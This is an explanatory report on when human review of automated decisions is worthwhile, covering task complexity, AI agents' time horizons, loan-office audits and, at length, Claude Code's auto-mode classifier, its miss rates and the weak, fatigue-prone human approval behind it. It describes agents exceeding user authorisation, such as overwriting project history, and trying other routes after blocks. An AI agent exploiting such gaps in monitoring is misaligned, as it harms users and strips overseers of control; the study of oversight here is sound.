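For comparison, Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every "too little data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to review and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. It sent slightly fewer cases to review on average (48.9% compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The type of verdict evidently provides information about errors that the confidence score doesn't. The number of records or steps an audit requires might too, but READY didn't test this.

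## Does task complexity show where a human reviewer helps?

The number of records or steps in an audit is one measure of its complexity. High complexity doesn't by itself mean that a human review is worthwhile. Machines make more mistakes on complex tasks, but so do people, who also take longer over them.

### Counting complexity

Wood's 1986 measure has three parts, which Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, summarise:

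- *Component complexity* is the number of distinct acts in a task and of information cues, the separate pieces of information that those acts require.
- *Coordinative complexity* is the extent to which the acts and cues depend on one another.
- *Dynamic complexity* is how much they change over time.

In the loan office, an application from the owner of two companies with income in a foreign currency is more complex than a salaried employee's in all three ways. The underwriter has more documents to read, and they depend on each other because one company's debts limit the income it can pay its owner. Exchange rates may also change before the underwriter finishes.

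*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) turns the three parts into a score of up to 19. The two applications below are invented.

| Part | Points | Salaried applicant | Company owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct acts | 0.5 each, up to 10 acts | 4 acts: 2 | 10 acts: 5 |
| Cues per act | 1 each, up to 5 cues | 1 cue: 1 | 3 cues: 3 |
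| Coordination | 1, 3 or 5 | Low: 1 | Networked: 5 |
| Change over time | 0, 2 or 4 | None: 0 | Low: 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 15 |

Doleh and colleagues chose the points to spread scores well across simple, moderate and complex tasks, not to predict errors, so a score of 15 doesn't mean a mistake is almost four times as likely as with a score of 4. When they added this score to three other complexity measures, the total had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of the text, even after they allowed for how complex each task was meant to be. Before an office builds such a score, it should check that the score predicts errors better than a page count does.

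These counts measure objective complexity, while workload ratings measure how hard a person finds the task. Neither measures how much work a person puts in. Figliè and colleagues note that people who are free to choose their method can avoid the complexity, for example by flipping a coin between two similar pairs of headphones instead of comparing them. Similarly, a reviewer can approve a long file after a quick look.

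### How people do on harder tasks

Figliè and colleagues gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks based on a simulated factory's data. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and each later task required more cues and more coordination between them. Some managers used a dashboard of charts, and the others used a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

| Task complexity | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Average time |
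|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.89 | 100 seconds |
| Medium | 0.85 | 194 seconds |
| High | 0.49 | 359 seconds |

The managers' workload ratings also rose with each task. Each task built on the last, so everyone did them in the same order, and fatigue may explain part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain much, since the median session lasted only 26 minutes and practice should have helped with the later tasks. The scores are only roughly comparable across tasks because each task had its own marking scheme.

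The chatbot helped least on the hardest task. On the easiest task, chatbot users scored 0.93 and dashboard users scored 0.86. On the hardest, chatbot users scored 0.47 and dashboard users 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Chatbot users were faster than dashboard users only on the easiest task. An office that gives its reviewers an AI assistant shouldn't assume it will make up for the difficulty of complex cases.

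Review times matter as much as accuracy, because the loan example has so far used a single review cost of 10 for every application. If a complex application took 3.6 times as long to review as a simple one, as in this experiment, its review would cost about 36. With an error cost of 100, review would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of error by more than 36 percentage points. The system gets only 30% of complex applications wrong, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth the cost unless a wrong decision cost more than 120. That is quite possible, since complex applications may well be for larger loans.

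The experiment compared two ways of helping people, so it doesn't show whether a machine working alone would have done better or worse.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Another way to study reviewers is to see what they do when the machine is wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a 2024 trip-planning experiment by Salimzadeh and colleagues. The 258 participants chose a plan, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final choice. The six conditions combined three levels of complexity with two kinds of uncertainty.

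When the advice was wrong, the share of final choices that were right ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across the six conditions, and the effect of complexity was significant (p < .001). A difference this large would matter a great deal for a review rule. Suppose a system is wrong 30% of the time. Reviewers who correct 20.9% of its errors can lower the error rate by at most six percentage points, while reviewers who correct 72.1% can lower it by up to 22. The loan office's original review cost requires an improvement of more than ten points, so only the second group could be worth paying for.

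However, a designer could easily misread the cause, because participants' final accuracy closely followed the accuracy of their first choices, made before they saw any advice. On average, 47.3% of first choices and 45.7% of final choices were right. When Liu adjusted for first-choice accuracy, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = .119).

Suppose people plan 70% of simple trips correctly on their own and 68% after bad advice, and that the figures for complex trips are 30% and 28%. A designer who sees only the figures after bad advice might conclude that complexity makes people much easier to mislead, and add warnings about trusting the AI. But the bad advice lowered accuracy by just two points in both cases, so even a perfect warning could recover only those two points. The larger problem is that people can't plan complex trips well, and giving them better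 information or sending the trips to a specialist would help more.

The raw effect still matters after Liu's adjustment. If complexity lowers people's unaided accuracy, it also lowers the number of machine errors they can correct. The adjusted analysis tests only whether people respond differently to bad advice when a task is complex.

The p-value of .119 is weak evidence that complexity has this effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. If complexity had no such effect, chance alone would still produce differences at least this large about 12% of the time. The experiment had only 86 people at each level of complexity. If their adjusted scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the margin of error for the difference between two levels would be about nine percentage points. An experiment of this size could therefore miss an effect nearly as large as the improvement the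 loan office needs.

Bad advice can do much more harm than it did in trip planning. Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% over the last five. Participants' unaided choices showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from the advice. For rules that change with the regime, this means that an office that measures its reviewers' error rate in normal conditions may underestimate it after drift, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

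### What managers prefer

Managers tend to think that complex work needs more oversight. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and randomly gave each manager one of two descriptions of entry-level work. One described standardised tasks such as data maintenance, and the other described tasks that need "professional judgement, contextual knowledge, and independent problem-solving", such as preparing individual recommendations.

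The managers then rated how important it was for a person to check AI results critically, on a scale from one to five. In the main analysis of 1,205 managers, the average was 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for complex ones (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.25). The difference may be small partly because the ratings were already close to the maximum. Complexity had a larger effect on managers' ratings of whether they would use AI instead of hiring someone, lowering the average by 0.54 points from 3.21.

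These ratings measure opinion, not the benefit of review. The survey involved no actual review, and the managers had no error rates to base their ratings on. The survey also doesn't use complexity in Wood's sense, because a task can require a lot of judgement but few steps.

Rost and Stephany expected this result because mistakes on complex tasks may be harder to detect and have worse consequences. Worse consequences are a reason to send complex tasks to reviewers, since each correction is more valuable, but harder detection is a reason not to, since reviewers will make fewer corrections. A lender that followed the managers' preference could send reviewers the applications they handle worst, as the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues suggests.

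### Task length as a measure for AI agents

The best-known measure of task difficulty for AI agents is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers time experts on software tasks, have an agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that links task length to the agent's chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. This length is measured in human working time, not the agent's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

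Tasks that are long in METR's sense are also complex in Wood's sense. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task has to be hard to split up, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem.

If t is the length of a task and T is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

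where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. Then b is 2/3, and the curve gives the figures in the middle column below.

The faster agents improve, the sooner a cut-off based on these figures would go out of date. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the horizons on METR's original plot. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. The last column assumes that the company keeps up with new models and that b stays the same.

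| Task length | Chance of success now | Chance of success a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 86% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 32% | 66% |

Suppose the company wants people to review tasks on which the agent's chance of success is below 80%. Its cut-off should be one hour now, two hours after four months and eight hours after a year. If it leaves the cut-off at one hour, reviewers will spend more and more of their time on work that is already right. If it switches to a cheaper, weaker model, the same cut-off could let too many failures through.

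The middle column also shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance. This agent has an even chance of completing an eight-hour task, but it reaches 95% success only on tasks of about six minutes. The six-minute figure is itself uncertain because it comes from the end of the curve. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

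### Why length is a rough guide

Resetting the cut-off with each new model isn't easy either, because the estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with horizons of about five and twelve hours. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a company relying on this estimate couldn't tell whether to leave its cut-off almost unchanged or raise it more than tenfold.

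The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more useful for deciding how often to revise a cut-off than for deciding where to set it.

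Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A review rule based on length would treat all of these tasks alike. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a person needs increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving a cut-off from 5 to 25 minutes would therefore change the number of reviews but do little to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

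The need for human review may depend more on the kind of task than on its length. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update of its plot included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A short task that depends on judgement might need review more than a long programming task with automatic tests.

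Horizons on a company's own work may also be much shorter than on METR's well-specified tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A company would do better to fit the curve to its own agents' results, separately for each kind of work.

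Even an accurate curve would give only the agent's chance of failing. METR measures how long people take to do a task, not how long they take to check someone else's work on it, and these times can differ widely. A reviewer can confirm in minutes that a day's programming passes a good set of tests, but may need most of a day to find a wrong assumption in a long analysis. To learn where review helps, the company would have to record, for each task length, how many of the agent's errors its reviewers correct, how many correct results they make wrong, and how long they take.

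## Coding agents: who checks each action, and when control returns to the user

A company can check a coding agent's work at the end of a task or check each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, at first asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. During 2026, Anthropic moved most of this checking to another AI model and kept manual approval as a fallback for sessions in which that model blocks too many actions. Anthropic has also published data on how well people check such actions, which helps in evaluating this fallback.

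### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people were involved in the work of agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. It counts tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey, by contrast, thought that checking mattered slightly more for complex work.

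The first of two reasons Anthropic suggests is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem inside the company, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Second, complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic couldn't measure how experienced its customers' users were, so this explanation relies on data from Claude Code. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working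 until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The 87% and 67% figures depend on labels that Anthropic's model Claude assigned for both complexity and human involvement. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds. This error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Even if Claude made no such mistakes on complex tasks, it would have to mislabel about 61% of the simple calls that had no human involvement to raise a true rate of 67% to 87%.

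A more serious possibility is that the two labels are linked. One of Anthropic's examples of a high-complexity task is "autonomously finding zero-day exploits", which target security flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. If Claude tended to rate a task as more complex because the agent was working alone, complex tasks would show less human involvement because of how Claude rated them.

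The figures also don't measure how much total attention a task gets. If a simple task takes three calls and a complex one takes 300, people would be involved in two or three calls on the first and about 200 on the second. And involvement can mean giving an instruction rather than reviewing an action.

### Questions from the agent

An agent can also return control by asking a question. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster with complexity. Anthropic found that the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%.

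No threshold produced this pattern. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and complex tasks probably contain more ambiguity. The result suggests that the agent can partly tell when it is uncertain, but Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. To find out, researchers would need to compare the finished work with what the agent would have produced without the user's answers.

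The February figures may also be out of date, because Claude Code's newer default setting encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them.

### A classifier in place of most prompts

That setting is *auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists it as the starting mode for all interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, and for those in the VS Code editor.

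In auto mode, each action goes through up to three checks, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, checks everything else, including most commands and any access to the internet.

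Users can also list actions that always require their approval. A team might do this for publishing code, for example, whatever the classifier decides.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model re-examines the action with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded the user's authorisation.

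| | Safe actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 1,000 safe actions, the filter alone would block 85 and the full classifier only four. The trade-off is that the full classifier misses about one in six unauthorised actions. That estimate is based on only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the classifier, so current error rates may differ.

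In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### When control returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode pauses only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then asks the user about the next action and resumes auto mode as soon as the user approves one. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total carries on through the session and resets only when it reaches 20. Users can't change either limit.

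Claude Code's auto mode responds to recent outcomes, like the factory rules that tighten inspection after failed lots. It pauses after three blocks in a row and restarts after a single approval. The factory rules instead make the strict state harder to leave than to enter, requiring five passes after two failures.

The limits of three blocks in a row and 20 blocks in total respond to different patterns. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions at random, 20 blocks would take about 5,000 actions, while three in a row would happen only about once in 16 million. But blocks tend to come in groups, because an agent that fails to reach a goal one way will often try another. If each block gave the next action a 50% chance of being blocked, three in a row would happen about once every 1,000 actions. The limit of 20 covers sessions in which the agent keeps running into blocks but takes harmless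 actions in between.

Three blocks in a row can mean that the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, which Anthropic gives as a reason for the rule. They can also mean that the classifier doesn't recognize a server or storage location as belonging to the user's company, which Anthropic's documentation describes as the usual cause. The count alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The rule also reacts to only one kind of classifier failure, blocking too many safe actions, because those blocks would accumulate and return control to the user. If a new version of the classifier started missing more dangerous actions, there would be fewer blocks and auto mode would pause less often. Only an audit of allowed actions could reveal this failure.

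Some sessions run without anyone present to answer a prompt. In March 2026, these sessions ended when they reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, so control doesn't pass to a human unless someone sets up another way to ask for permission.

### A test of human approval

To test how well people spot dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

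The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the simulated reviewers in Yu and colleagues' river study, whose mistakes were random, the testers made mistakes more often on the commands that the classifier missed.

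Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits with people paying less attention as prompts accumulate. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, some of the decline could come from comparing different people.

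The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no project to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the 89% therefore requires the false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately on an earlier version.

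Data from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been flagged for different reasons.

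Many users had also not been carefully approving actions by hand. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active users of the terminal version had created rules that allowed some commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

### When more prompts make review worse

If reviewers tire, each prompt can affect how well they handle later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* works out the consequences for coding agents in a simulation. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far, the reviewer's reliability is

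the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), once ℓ exceeds C.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

The simulation used 125 agent actions that the paper's author had labelled by hand. Of these, 83 count as dangerous, meaning that a person should have approved or blocked them. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

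| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does worse because each review makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. Reliability falls by two percentage points per review over a stretch of 40 reviews, so if the guard adds one review near the start of a long session, reliability is two points lower on each of those 40. If two-thirds of those actions are dangerous, as in this set, the reviewer misses about 40 × 0.02 × 2/3 = 0.53 more dangerous actions. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if the action has more than a 53% chance of being dangerous.

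Escalating more actions does harm in this model only if the extra actions are less risky than the ones whose review they weaken. If every action were equally likely to be dangerous, an extra review would always catch more than it caused the reviewer to miss, because 40 × 0.02 is only 0.8. The result therefore depends on a risk score that can identify at least some of the actions not worth reviewing.

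The simulation had no human participants. The shape of its fatigue curve is an assumption, and the finding that too much escalation does harm follows from it. The best escalation shares, 64% to 72%, also wouldn't carry over to ordinary coding, where far fewer than two-thirds of actions are dangerous.

The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and ends at 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start. Fewer prompts might bring a tired tester back from 5% to 17%, but that tester would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue explains only a small part of what the testers missed, so showing fewer prompts can't by itself make manual approval reliable.

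### Falling back on a weaker check

These results raise a problem for auto mode's fallback, which hands decisions to a person after repeated blocks. In the test, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. In the loan office's terms, the gap a − h is negative for such commands, because the error rate is higher after the human decision than before it.

The harm depends on how many blocked dangerous actions reach the user. The table below assumes that users do no better than the testers and that the agent abandons blocked actions that don't reach the user.

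| Blocked dangerous actions that reach the user | Dangerous actions stopped in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| One in ten | 81% |
| Half | 51% |
| All | 13% |

Anthropic doesn't report this share. The agent can ask the user after a single block, but repeated blocks are probably rare. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions contained a block.

Users are also likely to do better after a fallback than the testers did. They see far fewer prompts, so they should be less tired. Each prompt is also much more likely to involve a dangerous action, which gives users who know this a reason to read it. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. About 17% of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions.

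Users also have information that the classifier lacks, such as whether a server belongs to their company and what they meant by "clean up". When missing context has caused the blocks, the user can quickly decide whether the actions should go ahead, while refusing outright would stop legitimate work. But asking the user works only if they read the prompt instead of approving it out of habit, and no published test has measured how people respond to prompts after a fallback.

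A brief return to manual approval is also unlikely to restore a user's attention. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator benefited from ten minutes of manual control, but a Claude Code user only makes a yes-or-no decision, and one "yes" restarts auto mode.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents wear down the attention and skills that oversight requires. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and help users regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. This position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these measures on coding agents.

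Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice relies on reviewers being more careful than the average tester. A company that follows it should test its own reviewers, for example by occasionally showing them a harmless prompt that looks dangerous.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

People seem to review larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

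The two rates don't measure accuracy. If 99.9% of actions are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The tester study is much better evidence of carelessness. Users also reject plans when they want a different design or have changed their minds, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, a 39% rejection rate shows that many users read the plans and form an opinion.

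This suggests a different fallback. After three blocks, Claude Code could show the user the agent's goal, the actions the classifier blocked, and how the agent proposes to continue. The user would then decide on the approach instead of a single command. This proposal would need testing to see whether it helps users stop dangerous actions more often.

Approving a plan doesn't replace checking the actions that follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what the agent would do. An agent with a safe plan to tidy a database can still run a command that deletes the wrong table.

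People's judgment of larger choices may also depend heavily on the agent. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) ran a randomised trial in which 50 data analysts worked with a coding agent and then recommended a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts, who didn't know this, went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

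The trial shows that a person can make a considered decision, remember it accurately and still mostly reproduce the agent's preference. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad plan. An organisation that uses plan approval as an independent check could ask reviewers to write down their own approach before they see the agent's.

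## A worked design: complexity groups, audited accuracy and a regime switch

The loan office can combine complexity groups, audited accuracy and a regime switch in one rule. The illustrative design below uses parts from established methods and published models, but nobody has tested the combination, and the volumes and error rates are invented.

The office receives 1,000 applications a day, and its underwriters can read 160 of them carefully. Of those 160, 50 are for random audits and 10 are for checks on the reviewers, which leaves 100 for review. As before, a review costs 10 and a wrong decision costs 100.

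### Groups and thresholds

The office sorts applications by complexity before the system decides anything. An application counts as complex if the applicant owns a company, earns income in a foreign currency, or has a co-signer whose debts depend on that company. About 50 applications a day are complex. The office also checks past audits to see whether error rates differ between the groups, because if they don't, separate thresholds would split its data without any benefit.

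For complex applications, the office requests audited accounts, which cut the system's error rate from 30% to 5%, as in the original example. The general rule, 1 − h − L/W + μ, then gives the thresholds.

| Group | Regime | System wrong (a) | Wrong after review (h) | Overstated confidence (μ) | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Normal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Simple | Drift | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
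| Complex, with accounts | Normal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Complex, with accounts | Drift | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

Suppose 60 applications a day score below their threshold in normal conditions. Under drift, both thresholds are above 1, so every application should go to a person.

### Why reviewed cases can't show the error rate

Reviewers see only the applications that the system rated hardest. Suppose the system's drafts are wrong for 36% of the 60 escalated applications and 3% of the other 940. Its overall error rate is then about 5%, but the reviewers' records show 36%. Those records could stay the same even if the error rate among the other 940 rose to 20%.

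This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the system it would replace.

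More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of the outcomes are visible, half of them zeros and half ones. One model always predicts zero and the other always predicts one, so they do equally well on the visible outcomes. The first is much better if all the hidden outcomes are zeros, and the second is much better if they are all ones, but the visible records are identical in both cases.

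The office therefore draws its 50 audits at random from all 1,000 applications. On average, the error rate in the audits equals the true rate of 5%. Including the escalated cases would raise that average to about 22%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that a plain average over selectively audited cases can be badly wrong, and requires every case to have some chance of an audit. An office can audit some kinds of application more often than others, as long as it knows each application's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

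Auditing only the applications that the system rejects would leave a similar gap. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which studies errors in the labels AI models assign to records such as job postings, describes checking only the flagged records as common practice. It shows that this misses the records the model should have flagged. For the office, those would be the bad loans that the system approved.

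The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that audits usually happen after a decision has taken effect and don't help people whose cases aren't selected. It recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. In this design the threshold already directs more review to those cases, so the audits can be random.

### Measuring the reviewers

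An underwriter decides each audited application without seeing the system's answer, and a senior underwriter settles any disagreement. Similarly, in each of the ten daily checks on reviewers, a second underwriter decides an application that a colleague has already reviewed, without seeing the colleague's decision or the system's. EDPS describes such parallel decisions as a way to stop the first judgment from biasing the second.

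Ten checks a day produce 150 in three weeks. If three of them reveal a reviewer's error, the best estimate of h is 2%, and the true rate is probably below 6%. That range is wide, but it is precise enough for the office to decide whether to review simple applications after drift, because review is then worthwhile as long as h is below 10%.

The table assumes that h stays at 2% after drift. Suppose instead that reviewers always miss two-fifths of the system's errors. Then h is 2% in normal conditions and 8% under drift, where the gap a − h shrinks from 18 percentage points to 12. The drift threshold for simple applications falls from 1.03 to 0.97, so the system would decide its most confident cases without human review.

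The office can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by occasionally giving them test files in which the system's answer is known to be wrong. Threat Image Projection, which EDPS describes, does something similar in airport security. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 test errors, the office could estimate their catch rate at 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points.

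If everyone accepts the same forged payslip, neither method finds the error and the office records the decision as correct. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which presents a method for choosing what to audit, likewise treats experts' answers as correct, though it acknowledges that they can be wrong. Its method also lets an auditor check the results after each audit and stop as soon as they are precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop.

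### Repayments that come late or never

Repayments arrive too late to control the regime switch, so the design bases the switch on audits and later uses repayments to check the underwriters who did the audits. If borrowers they considered safe default more often than expected, the underwriters' standards need correcting.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Because the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing, the default rate if the bank had accepted everyone could be anywhere from 1.7%, with no defaults among the rejected applicants, to 61%, with all of them defaulting.

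Lenders often fill this gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* argues that the bank's data don't contain the information needed for the correction. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while causing a collapse in recall, the share of real cases the model detects.

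Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between visible and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics, then calculates the range that limit allows. If we treat all the German applicants as alike for simplicity, a limit of two would put the default rate among rejected applicants between 2.2% and 8.1%. With a limit of five, it could be as high as 18%. The bank rejected the applicants it considered riskiest, so the smaller limit would be hard to defend.

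The office can narrow the range by finding some of the missing outcomes. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, uses credit reports to see whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans and cards. If each report costs money, the office should buy those that would reduce the uncertainty most. Mansouri tested this kind of targeting by hiding known loan repayments and then revealing some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large prediction losses when the method selected them, compared with 16% when they were selected at random. The result concerns only large losses at a fixed cut-off, so targeted purchases should supplement the random audits, not replace them.

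Default on a credit card is still only a rough guide to default on this office's loans. To get more direct evidence, the office would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject, and bear the losses.

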